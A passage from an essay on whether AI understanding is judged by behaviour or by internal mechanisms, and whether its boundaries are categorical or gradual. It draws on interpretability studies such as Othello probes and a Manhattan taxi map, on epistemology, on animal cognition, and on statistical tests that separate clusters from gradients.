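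Finally, people have to be able to do the task under similar conditions. Nobody can look at a list of 10,000 swaps and immediately say where the cups end up. We work through it one swap at a time, probably with a pencil, much as a model does with a chain of thought. We do have one advantage over a one-pass transformer, because we read in order and our thinking time grows with the length of the text. A sceptic could fairly argue from this, but the argument would apply only to models that have to answer at once.

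Many people commit the redescription fallacy by concluding, without a theorem, that a language model can't really be reasoning because it just predicts the next token. A perceptron just adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and from that description you can prove that it can't compute XOR. Nobody has derived a similar limit from "it predicts the next token", which describes the model's output but not how the model produces it. If the text so far is a list of swaps followed by "The final order is", the next tokens are the solution to the cup problem, and a model that always predicts them correctly has to solve it somehow.

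A model might do that by tracking the cups or by remembering a similar list. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's chess moves are less impressive once you know that its training data contained thousands of games. We can't tell from the design or the training objective which method a particular model uses, so we have to look at what it learned.

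## Understanding as internal organisation acquired in training

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on written records of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. One was trained on games of random legal moves and the other on expert games. Neither network was given the board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Li's team then measured which squares influenced each network's choice of move. The network trained on random games used only the squares that made its move legal, while the one trained on expert games also used distant squares that had no bearing on legality, much as an expert considers the whole board.

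Under the mechanistic criterion, one of these networks can understand Othello better than the other even though they have the same architecture, because training produced different structures inside them. The mechanistic criterion can also give a different result from the behavioural one. Block's table machine would talk as well as any person but still fail the mechanistic criterion, since it only matches strings.

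### From decoding to use

It takes a lot of work to show that something inside a network represents a board. Beckmann and Queloz describe four kinds of evidence, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Researchers can decode the thing from the network's internal activity.
2. The activity is specific to that thing and doesn't merely go along with something broader.
3. Changing the activity changes what the network does, in the way you would expect.
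4. The network uses the activity to succeed at its task.

To decode the board, Li's team trained probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read one fact, such as whether a square is empty, from the list of numbers **x** that a layer of the network produces. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum,

**w** · **x** + *b*,

and answers yes if the result is positive. Simple probes made many errors, but more complicated ones got the error rate down to 1.7%.

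A sceptic could object that a complicated probe may be computing the board itself. You could probably recover the jet streams from the variables of a climate model too, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered this objection by testing whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Simple probes could then read the board almost perfectly. These probes only take a weighted sum, which can't compute much, so the network must have done most of the computation.

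Specificity is easier to see in a language model. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature (usually a direction in the space of a layer's activity) in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also have responded to these, but this one was most active only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

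For the third kind of evidence, Li's team changed the colour of a disc in the network's internal board, and the network proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. Li compares the network to a crow that has listened to Othello games through a window and keeps a grid of seeds on its perch. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow calls a move that fits the new arrangement, it must be using the grid.

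The fourth kind of evidence is harder to get, because a feature can affect the output without helping. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature strongly affects the output, but not that it helps Claude answer questions about bridges. The Othello result is better evidence, because altering the network's internal board led it to produce the right moves for the altered board. But Nanda's team found that the network relied less on its board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are left.

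### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding connects the many appearances of one thing, as the bridge feature does. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts. Some of these facts are fixed, such as which sport Michael Jordan played, and some change, such as the position in an Othello game. *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them. Their main example of this third tier is a small network that first memorised sums on a clock face of 113 numbers and later learned to compute them as rotations around a circle.

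A general procedure isn't enough for principled understanding, the top tier. Many language models have a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text, the circuit makes "Jordan" a more likely prediction after the next "Michael". It works on any words, even random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

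They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to general rules, and don't claim that it works mainly at the top tier. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route boosts sports in general, including football, while another boosts basketball in particular.

Researchers can partly separate this mixture. Merullo and colleagues removed model components that mattered only for particular inputs. The model got worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

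However, a model can contain the right mechanism and still give the wrong answer. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that correctly processed an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did worse on Wu and colleagues' logic problems when the premises were false.

### A map of Manhattan

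In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Almost every turn the transformers predicted was legal, and they often found good routes.

Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is weak evidence of understanding. In a game where two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, a player who knows nothing about the board and picks columns blindly will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

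So they also tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a correct map should allow the same onward routes from both. If two routes end at different intersections, it should allow at least one onward route from one intersection that it rejects from the other. These tests revealed many inconsistencies. When the researchers reconstructed a map from a network's routes, it had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. Route planning also broke down when they forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

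In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a fairly good map. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also altered the network's record of the taxi's position to place it next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the turn that would have reached the destination from the altered position on at least one ride. The evidence for streets was weaker. When they activated the network's representation of an intersection and gave it a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets.

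They traced the illegal turns to how the network tracks its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small space, so their encodings overlap. After many moves, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. The network had hardly any practice with this. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in the test behind the strange map. When the researchers removed the interfering signals, the probability of an illegal turn fell by between 63% and 90% in the four main kinds of failure.

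Whether this network has recovered the map depends partly on the criterion. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by output. The network must be able to generate every valid route and no invalid one, so a single illegal turn counts against it, whatever its internal organisation. Beckmann and colleagues interpret the network as having the map but sometimes losing its place on it. Similarly, a taxi driver who knows every street but loses her bearings after 60 turns does know Manhattan in one ordinary sense, though she is less reliable on long trips.

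The re-analysis doesn't overturn the whole earlier study. Its detailed account of the map and the illegal turns covers the network trained on random routes, but Vafa's team also trained networks on shortest routes and on slightly altered versions of them. Two of the re-analysis's three authors also devised the framework it supports, so it would be good to see another group repeat the work.

### Planets without Newton

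Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way. Newton's laws explained the orbits and applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits would arrive at Newton's laws on its own.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

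F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already used Newton's mechanics should have found this easy, but its forces were poor. The researchers also ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's.

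If the network's predictions were simply bad, a formula search could easily produce a different odd formula each time, so the five formulas don't show that the network contained five laws.

The test is also harder than it looks, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the network could learn very little about the planets' masses from their positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. The comparison system that did recover Newton's law was given the masses as inputs. But the lack of information about mass doesn't fully explain the network's errors, because the network had access to the distances, and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

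The study is still good evidence that a network can predict orbits extremely well without learning Newton's mechanics in a form it can reuse. Its results for Othello point the same way. The researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples and checked whether two games that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70. An untrained transformer scored 0.71, so learning the game hadn't improved the score.

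Nanda's probes could nevertheless read the board almost perfectly. One possible explanation for the difference is that a network can use its representation of the board to choose moves without drawing on it when it learns something else. Vafa's team also found that their networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in Manhattan, where intersections with the same exits had similar encodings. In both cases, the networks seem to have learned best the distinctions that helped them predict the next move. Evidence that a network uses a representation successfully in one task is therefore evidence about that task, and another task may need distinctions that its training did not require.

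### Unlikely, impossible and inconceivable

Chilling a drink with ice is ordinary, chilling it with snow is less usual, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday makes no sense. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for these four categories inside 11 language models.

They gave each model pairs of sentences from different categories, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking it inside a sigh. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activity on one sentence from its activity on the other, then averaged the differences to get a direction for each distinction. They classified new sentences by how far each lay along that direction. The new sentences included other kinds of impossibility, such as a person being born with wings, and other kinds of nonsense, such as a laptop buying a teacher. In the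 models with at least two billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as classifying sentences by the probability the model gave them.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, had found that these probabilities also put the four categories in the right order on average. But the probabilities can be misleading when a nonsensical sentence uses related words. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes less sense than the same sentence ending in "traveler", but its words are more closely related. The internal directions handled such cases reliably.

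They also matched people's uncertainty quite well. In one study, 53% of people thought someone could stay awake for five days, and 5% thought someone could clean a cloud. Predictions from the internal directions of one model, Gemma-2-9B, were 67% and 9%. Predictions from its sentence probabilities were 63% and 57%, so they barely distinguished the two events.

This is strong evidence that the categories can be decoded, and the results on new kinds of sentence make it less likely that the directions pick up something narrower. The evidence that the directions affect behaviour is more tentative. When Lepori and colleagues pushed a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, towards the inconceivable, its suggestions for what someone might measure furniture with included "word". But pushing it towards the impossible produced "laser", which can easily be used to measure furniture. Lepori and colleagues don't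 show that models rely on these directions to succeed at any task.

The smaller models did clearly worse, but size may not be the only reason. Four of the six belong to the GPT-2 family, which is older than the others and was trained on much less text.

### Is the criterion circular?

A critic could argue that the mechanistic criterion reduces to the behavioural one. Researchers say the Othello network represents the board because its internal activity leads to legal moves, and they would have called the same activity noise if it had led to nonsense. The fourth kind of evidence even requires success. On this view, examining the mechanisms adds nothing, because behaviour already decides which of them count.

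Behaviour helps researchers find mechanisms, but the mechanistic criterion is distinct from the behavioural one. Evidence about a mechanism can overturn a judgement based on behaviour, in either direction. Coughs similarly helped doctors find the viruses that cause colds, but a doctor who knows about the virus can tell that one person with a cough doesn't have a cold and that another with no symptoms does. The Manhattan network looked as if it had no coherent map, but it had a good one. The table machine gives excellent answers but has no mechanism that connects anything.

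Part of the objection still holds, because somebody has to decide which mechanisms count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz take their definition from epistemology, where to understand is to see connections. Philosophers arrived at that definition by thinking about people, and largely about what people who understand can do. This isn't viciously circular, but it means the findings won't persuade anyone who starts from a different definition. Searle could accept every result about Othello and reply that the network still only manipulates symbols.

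A practical difficulty is that researchers who find nothing may have looked for the wrong description. Li's team knew what an Othello board looks like and Beckmann's team had a map of Manhattan, so they knew what to look for, but there is no agreed map of politics. Even with Othello, simple probes failed until Nanda's team described the discs from the player's point of view.

### Shortcuts in machines and people

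Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 with several mechanisms at once, none of which can do the sum alone. One estimates that the answer is around 92, and others work out how it ends, including one that finds the last digit, 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95.

Using shortcuts doesn't seem enough to rule out understanding here, since the parts fit together and work for sums the model has never seen. The orbit network seems quite different, because whatever it used to predict positions was little help with forces. Under the working definition, a collection of shortcuts can amount to understanding if they connect the parts of a subject well enough to handle new cases. It's harder to say how many exceptions and special rules such a collection can contain before it is just a list.

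A stricter criterion would probably exclude people too, because we also use rules of thumb and judge arguments partly by whether we believe their conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz accept this but think that people, unlike AI models, can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations that cover more. That seems true of people at their best, but many of us go years without doing so in the subjects we are supposed to understand.

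Nobody has put a human brain through all four steps for a subject like politics either. Researchers can copy a network, change one part and run it again, which they can't do with a brain. If we refused to credit a machine with understanding until researchers had identified its mechanisms, we would be holding it to a stricter standard than people, which is the kind of treatment Turing objected to. It would be fairer to treat mechanisms as extra evidence, which matters most when we have reason to think a system produces its answers very differently from how a person would.

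### How much anyone has examined

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. The most complete explanations are of small networks that do one narrow task, such as playing Othello or adding hours on a clock.

Work on large models is patchier. Researchers have identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and traced how Claude 3.5 models handle particular prompts, including how they plan poems and refuse requests. But a list of features doesn't explain how they work together, and an explanation of how a model handles one prompt may not apply to the next. Researchers still disagree about the main tool for finding features, partly because some of what it finds may be a statistical artefact.

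These Claude models are several generations old. Nobody has yet traced the mechanisms behind most of what the newest models can do, and applying the criterion would require knowing those mechanisms.

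## What it means for a boundary to be categorical

The colleague who gave GPT-4o no credit for its ABAB poem thought a system either grasps a rhyme scheme or doesn't, while the teacher thought a system could partly grasp one. Calling the line between having and lacking an ability "categorical" can mean at least four things, and each can be true when the others are false.

1. **A score jumps.** A student gets 48% in March and 52% in June, and the pass mark is 50%. The result changes from fail to pass, but the student has only learned a little more of the same material in the same way, and could have passed in March with some luck.
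2. **There are no intermediate cases.** A tug-of-war team can have eight people or nine, but not eight and a half. The ninth person adds some pull, but the team still pulls in the same way, and a team of eight can win too.
3. **The mechanism changes.** A hybrid car sets off on its electric motor and switches to petrol as it speeds up. The speed rises smoothly, both motors run together for a while, and either could drive the car at 30 miles an hour.
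4. **The ability is impossible on one side.** A child who can reach 1.5 metres can't touch a shelf at 1.6 metres without something to stand on. As she grows, the gap closes a millimetre at a time, and she never needs a new way of reaching.

Each layer added to a transformer slightly raises the maximum number of cup swaps it can track in one pass.

The working definition of a categorical boundary requires missing intermediate cases or a change of mechanism, so a jump in a score isn't enough. Missing intermediate cases can be trivial, though. No network lies between one with 405 billion weights and one with 405 billion and one, but the extra weight makes no noticeable difference. A gap is interesting when the systems on either side of it have very different abilities.

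### Sudden along which variable?

Whether ice melts suddenly or gradually depends on the variable you plot the melting against. If you plot the share of the ice that has melted against temperature, it jumps from none to all at 0 °C. If you plot it against the heat supplied, it rises in a straight line. Melting a kilogram of ice at 0 °C takes about 334 kilojoules, so half of it has melted after 167 kilojoules.

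Learning can also look sudden in individuals but gradual across a group. Suppose 30 children each learn to ride a bike in one afternoon, at ages ranging from four to eight. Each child learns suddenly, but the share who can ride rises gradually over four years. Researchers who average over many training runs of a network could likewise miss a sudden change in each run.

For AI systems, the variable might be model size, training time or design. A claim that an ability appears suddenly as models grow is about the differences between finished models, and doesn't establish whether any of them acquired the ability suddenly during training. Similarly, two living species can differ widely even though their ancestors changed only slightly from each generation to the next.

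Some variables also combine several quantities. People sometimes compare a jump in a language model's accuracy to water freezing or boiling. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" can cover a huge body of text, billions of interdependent weights, or both. If a larger model can suddenly do long division, the cause may be its size or the worked examples in its extra text.

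### Bald men and vague borders

If you pull out a man's 100,000 hairs one at a time, no single removal seems to make him bald. But if removing one hair never makes anyone bald, then he still isn't bald when he has no hair left, which is absurd.

Philosophers disagree about why this reasoning fails. Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact number of hairs at which baldness begins, although nobody can know it. Others think the word "bald" has no exact border. On either view, some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't. Likewise, understanding the US Civil War is different from not understanding it, even if no particular page of the textbook takes a student from one to the other.

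The lack of a sharp border between bald and hairy men counts against a *categorical* boundary in the number of hairs, since there are many intermediate cases. The difference between them is real but gradual.

A word can also be vague even when the things it describes differ by definite steps. For example, "heavy element" has no exact cutoff, but chemical elements differ by whole numbers of protons. So if we are unsure whether a system "understands", the reason may be that the word is vague, and the systems may still fall into separate groups.

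### When to say "she understands"

Epistemologists widely accept that understanding comes in degrees, but they explain the degrees differently. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, distinguishes three strategies. Grimm starts from a minimum, a reliable grasp of what depends on what, which young children and some animals can reach, and then describes how that grasp can improve. Kareem Khalifa and Christoph Kelp start from the best possible understanding and measure how close someone comes to it. Daniel Wilkenfeld measures understanding directly, by how accurately a person represents something and which good inferences they can draw.

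*Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp, 2015) defines maximal understanding of a phenomenon as knowing everything about it, with all of that knowledge fully connected. Kelp imagines someone who knows why a piece of litmus paper turned red but understands little, because they learned each relevant fact from a different person in a different language and haven't yet put the facts together.

Kelp also explains how we can say flatly that someone "understands" when understanding is a matter of degree. The context supplies a task, and the statement is true if the person's knowledge is close enough to the maximum that they would probably succeed at the task, assuming they have the other skills it requires. In an example he borrows from Wilkenfeld, primary school teachers discussing an exam can truly say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, but a committee hiring a geography professor would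 have to say that the same pupil, with the same knowledge, doesn't.

On this account, a yes-or-no verdict is like a pass mark. The teacher and the colleague could agree about how much GPT-4o grasped and disagree about the verdict only because the colleague has a harder task in mind. But if the colleague thinks partial understanding is impossible, Kelp's account doesn't reconcile them.

Baumberger doubts that the maximum is the same in every context, so he prefers to measure understanding directly. He also finds it unclear why Grimm's more advanced, "reflective" understanding counts as a higher degree of understanding rather than understanding plus something else. Reflective understanding requires being able to put into words what depends on what, and this isn't just more of what an animal has. A scale from a little understanding to a lot could therefore include a difference in kind partway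 along.

The everyday use of "understand" may not be a good guide to where a categorical boundary lies. In four experiments, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) found that when someone had very little explanatory information, people were less willing to say that the person "understands" than that they "know". How reluctant people were was related to how willing they were to defer to others, and the researchers think we use "understand" partly to pick out experts worth listening to. If so, the point at which we say someone understands depends partly on whose advice we need.

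### Baboons and Darwin's "difference of degree"

Darwin held that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the difference is one of kind. They accept that many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as whether two objects look alike, but think that only people can reason systematically about relations *between* relations. Even preschool children see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

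One of their best pieces of evidence is a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues with two baboons and two people. Each saw 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and had to choose another set of icons with the same relation. Both species learned to do this, even with new icons. The researchers then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were alike, but fell to chance when they were different.

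Penn and colleagues' explanation is that the baboons were comparing how much *variety* there was in each set. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the set that each kind of icon makes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and 16 different ones have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4. Two identical icons still have an entropy of 0, but two different ones have an entropy of only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. That would explain why the baboons had trouble only with the different pairs.

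If this is right, the baboons and people got similar scores on the 16-icon task by different mechanisms. It is less clear that this difference separates people from all other animals. Two baboons is a very small sample, and Penn and colleagues report that some chimpanzees, three orangutans and a gorilla passed matching tasks with only two items. They argue that these apes could still have been comparing amounts of variety. If so, we can't tell which mechanism an animal uses from a pass on the two-item task, and evidence for a boundary between humans and other animals has to come from other tasks. People's answers also depend somewhat on variety, and most people sharply distinguish no difference from any difference, but apparently not all do.

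Most of the published responses vigorously opposed them, according to *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), a blog post about the debate, and several cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought they might have dismissed animals' abilities too quickly.

Suddendorf (2008) objected that the gap looks like a difference in kind only because all our closest relatives have died out. If they were still alive, we might find a series of minds between a chimpanzee's and ours. On his view, the absence of intermediate minds today doesn't show that they are impossible.

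Penn and colleagues agree that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe the discontinuity as one in the *degree* to which minds approximate a system that manipulates structured symbols by rules. Their view therefore allows a sharp difference among living species to have evolved gradually. Darwin also didn't think a difference of degree had to be small. In a passage quoted in Penn's *why are we so odd?!* (2011), he says the gap between us and even an improved ape would remain "immense".

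### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues for a difference in kind in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He describes small improvements that suddenly make a system universal, meaning able to do everything in some domain. Number systems are one of his examples. The largest ordinary Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms or a new symbol. With ten digits whose value depends on their place, a million takes only seven digits, and no larger number requires a new symbol.

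His argument about minds goes roughly like this:

1. Computers are universal too. In an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he says that a computer could in principle emulate, as finely as you like, everything that physics requires an object to do. So a suitable program could do whatever a brain does.
2. People are universal explainers. By making guesses, criticising them and building whatever tools they need, they can in principle explain anything that has an explanation.
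3. Nothing can explain more than everything, so no higher kind of explainer is possible.
4. So a machine that thinks in this sense would be the same kind of thing as a person. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic account of his views, quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person".

The claim about computers doesn't establish the claim about people. A laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it doesn't explain anything without the right program. Deutsch agrees that this program is missing. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he says that what distinguishes human brains is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". He therefore needs a separate reason to think that the ability to explain arrives all at once. In his book, he accepts that intermediate levels of universality are conceivable. He doubts them because thinking and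 related attributes, such as consciousness, seem to have arrived in humans in a single jump, and because he knows of no plausible argument that they belong to different levels. But he concedes that we have little explanation of any of these attributes, which makes it hard to be confident about how they arrived.

It's easy to prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number. Nobody has a similar proof that people can explain everything. We have explained a great deal, which is also what we would expect if our abilities were large but limited.

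Deutsch's claim about universality, even if correct, describes what people could do with unlimited time and memory. Two universal computers can differ a million-fold in speed, and two universal explainers could differ greatly in how much they explain in a lifetime. His boundary also concerns the ability to explain *anything*, whereas most questions about understanding concern one subject. A system that is not a universal explainer might still understand Othello, and might understand it better or worse than another such system.

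### Emergence without a jump

AI researchers often call an ability "emergent" if it appears suddenly as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues think this misuses a term from the science of complex systems. You could describe flowing water by giving the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities without tracking the molecules. For them, emergence requires a new, simpler description like this, one that still predicts what the system will do. The change that makes such a description possible can be gradual.

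For a language model, they want evidence of such an economy inside the network. There would have to be a fairly small set of internal variables that explain its behaviour without reference to the individual weights. They list five conditions, at least some of which usually hold when something emerges:

- The parts form a new organisation as their number grows.
- The system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes.
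- The system makes use of compressed internal representations.
- It finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- It can use what it gained from one task on different tasks.

Only the second involves a sudden change, and even that counts as emergence only if the new organisation allows a new description. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't work until someone adds the last control loop, which makes its performance jump without anything having emerged.

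They consider the Othello network's internal board a possible case of emergence, with two reservations. Another study described the board as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less economical than it first seemed. They also think there is only weak evidence that the board causes the network's moves. The second reservation seems too strict, since Li's team changed the network's moves by altering the board. The first is more serious, because a description that needs a long list of special rules may not simplify much.

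Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies the term "emergent" more broadly. He argues that a network's ability to recognise cats belongs to the whole network rather than to any single neuron or layer, and gives this as a reason to call it emergent. But the same seems true of almost everything a trained network can do, whether learned suddenly or slowly, so this criterion doesn't help much in finding boundaries.

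Krakauer and colleagues' criterion is more useful here because it requires a change of mechanism. A graph of scores therefore can't establish whether an ability is emergent. They admit that nobody can yet predict which tasks larger models will manage by extending their existing mechanisms and which will require internal reorganisation.

### Either criterion, either kind of boundary

Behavioural and architectural criteria can each set either a sharp or a gradual boundary. Behaviour may seem to go with gradual boundaries because test scores can take many values, and architecture with sharp ones because a network either has a component or lacks it.

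| | Categorical | Gradual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Behavioural criterion** | A system understands a concept only if it would judge every relevant case correctly, as in Mancoridis and colleagues' formal definition. | A system understands more as it answers more kinds of question correctly, as the teacher thinks. |
| **Architectural criterion** | Only a design that builds thoughts from symbols by rules can understand, and any other design has no understanding at all. | A design allows more understanding the longer the series of events it can track, so each added layer helps a little. |

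A boundary could be both architectural and gradual, since the number of layers is part of a network's design before training and engineers can add layers one at a time.

The mechanistic criterion leaves the same choice open. Chen and colleagues describe a view on which a system has a deeper understanding if its internal model includes more basic principles. A model containing Newton's laws of motion would be deeper than one containing only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. This is a difference of degree, but a system that went from Kepler's laws to Newton's could also have changed how it predicts a planet's position.

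Deutsch believes the boundary is sharp but accepts neither criterion in the table. He doesn't think a specially designed computer is necessary, since any universal computer could run the right program. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, he also thinks that no behavioural test can identify a machine with general intelligence, because an observer can't tell how much of the machine's knowledge its program created and how much somebody put in.

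## What evidence separates a boundary from a gradient

When people claim that AI systems cross a sharp line, their evidence is usually a graph with a steep rise in it. By itself, a steep rise is weak evidence of a categorical boundary, because a gradient can produce one too. Take the logistic curve, a common model of growth and learning:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))).

Here y is the score, x₀ is the point where it reaches 50%, and k is the steepness. The score passes 10% at x₀ − (ln 9)/k and 90% at x₀ + (ln 9)/k, so the rise between them takes

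2 ln 9 / k ≈ 4.39/k

units of x. If k is 100, the rise takes only 0.044 units and looks like a cliff. But every score between 0% and 100% still occurs somewhere on the curve, and one formula describes all of it.

How steep the curve looks also depends on the axis. Suppose a family of models follows this curve, with x as the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, k = 4.39 and the halfway point at 10 billion parameters. The rise then spans a tenfold increase in size, from about 3.2 billion to 32 billion parameters. On a linear axis from zero to a trillion parameters, it takes up less than 3% of the width. If the axis stops at 40 billion, it takes up about 70% and looks gradual. The value of k also depends on the units of x, so the same curve has k = 1.32 if x counts doublings.

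The choice of model sizes matters as much. If developers had released only two models from this family, with 2 billion and 50 billion parameters, the scores would be 4% and 96%, with nothing between them. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters would have scored 34% and 66%.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports "phase transitions" from a comparison of just two sizes of Llama model, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One measure was the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a model's internal states as it reasoned. For legal problems this number fell from 501 to 274, while for mathematics it stayed at 501. The fall may be real, but two sizes are too few to tell whether it was sudden or gradual. If the number fell in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, a 24-billion-parameter model would score about 388. The models also came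 from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size wasn't the only difference. And since 501 appears three times, it may be the highest number the method could return, in which case the mathematics result would mean little.

Zhao (2026) recommends in *From Approximation to Emergence* that anyone who claims a sudden change first name the series of models, the range of questions and the scoring rule. The choice of scoring rule alone can create a jump.

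### Do the cases form clusters?

Ten training runs of the same model could average 50% on a test because all ten scored 50%, or because five scored 0% and five scored 100%. A graph of averages would show the same point in both cases. The individual scores would suggest a gradient in the first case and a lack of intermediate scores in the second.

The statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published a test for this in 1985, called the dip test. Let F(x) be the share of cases that score x or less. If the cases form one cluster, F climbs more and more steeply up to the peak of the cluster and then levels off. The dip is the largest vertical gap between F and the closest curve G that has this shape:

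D = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

The dip, D, is 0.25 for the five runs at 0% and five at 100%, which is its maximum. When all ten runs score 50%, one cluster fits perfectly. Researchers then calculate how often scores drawn at random from a uniform distribution would produce a dip as large as theirs.

If a boundary has no intermediate cases, two clusters should remain however many cases you add near the line, whereas on a gradient the added cases should fill the gap. But a test whose questions are almost equally difficult can produce two clusters from a smooth spread of ability, because weaker models get nearly all of them wrong and stronger ones get nearly all of them right. Two distinct groups can also look like a continuum, since two equally large bell-shaped groups with the same spread merge into a single hump if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart.

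Even if ten runs all scored 50%, that wouldn't prove that each had a partial grasp of the subject. If half the questions were sums that needed carrying, every run might have got all of those wrong and all the others right. You would have to check the scores on each kind of question to find out.

Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, claim to have found two clusters of this sort inside larger language models. They scored each internal state by how much of its activity is concentrated in a few numbers, and they describe two bands of scores in the larger models but only one in the smaller ones. They judged this from a heat map and report no dip test. Even if the bands are separate, they divide states within a model, not models that have an ability from models that lack it.

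### Taxometrics

Two groups can also be real even if they overlap on each individual measure. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed "taxometric" methods to find such groups from how several measures vary together. They first used these methods to test Meehl's conjecture that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct category.

One of these methods would work like this for arithmetic. Give many models tests of addition, subtraction and multiplication, sort the models by their addition scores and divide them into slices. Within each slice, calculate the covariance of the other two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Now suppose the models fall into two groups, those that can carry and those that can't, and that the two scores are unrelated within each group. In a slice where a share *p* of the models can carry, the covariance is

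p(1 − p) × a × b,

where *a* and *b* are the gaps between the two groups' average scores in subtraction and multiplication. It is zero in a slice drawn from one group and highest in a slice drawn equally from both, so a graph of the slices has a hump in the middle. If the ability is a gradient, the covariance should stay roughly level.

For years researchers judged such graphs by eye. Many now simulate two datasets that resemble their own, one with categories and one without, and calculate an index from 0 to 1 that shows which is the closer match. Values above 0.55 favour a category, and values below 0.45 favour a continuous dimension.

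*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings that used the index, mostly about personality and mental disorders. Of these, 75.7% favoured a dimension, 16.7% a category, and 7.6% were ambiguous. Among 185 findings that didn't use the index, 57.8% favoured a category. The difference remained after Haslam and colleagues allowed for the subjects of the studies, and they conclude that many of the earlier categories were spurious. The findings are a good reason to distrust graphs that researchers have judged by eye, but because almost all of them are about people, they are a poor guide to how often categories occur among AI systems with different designs.

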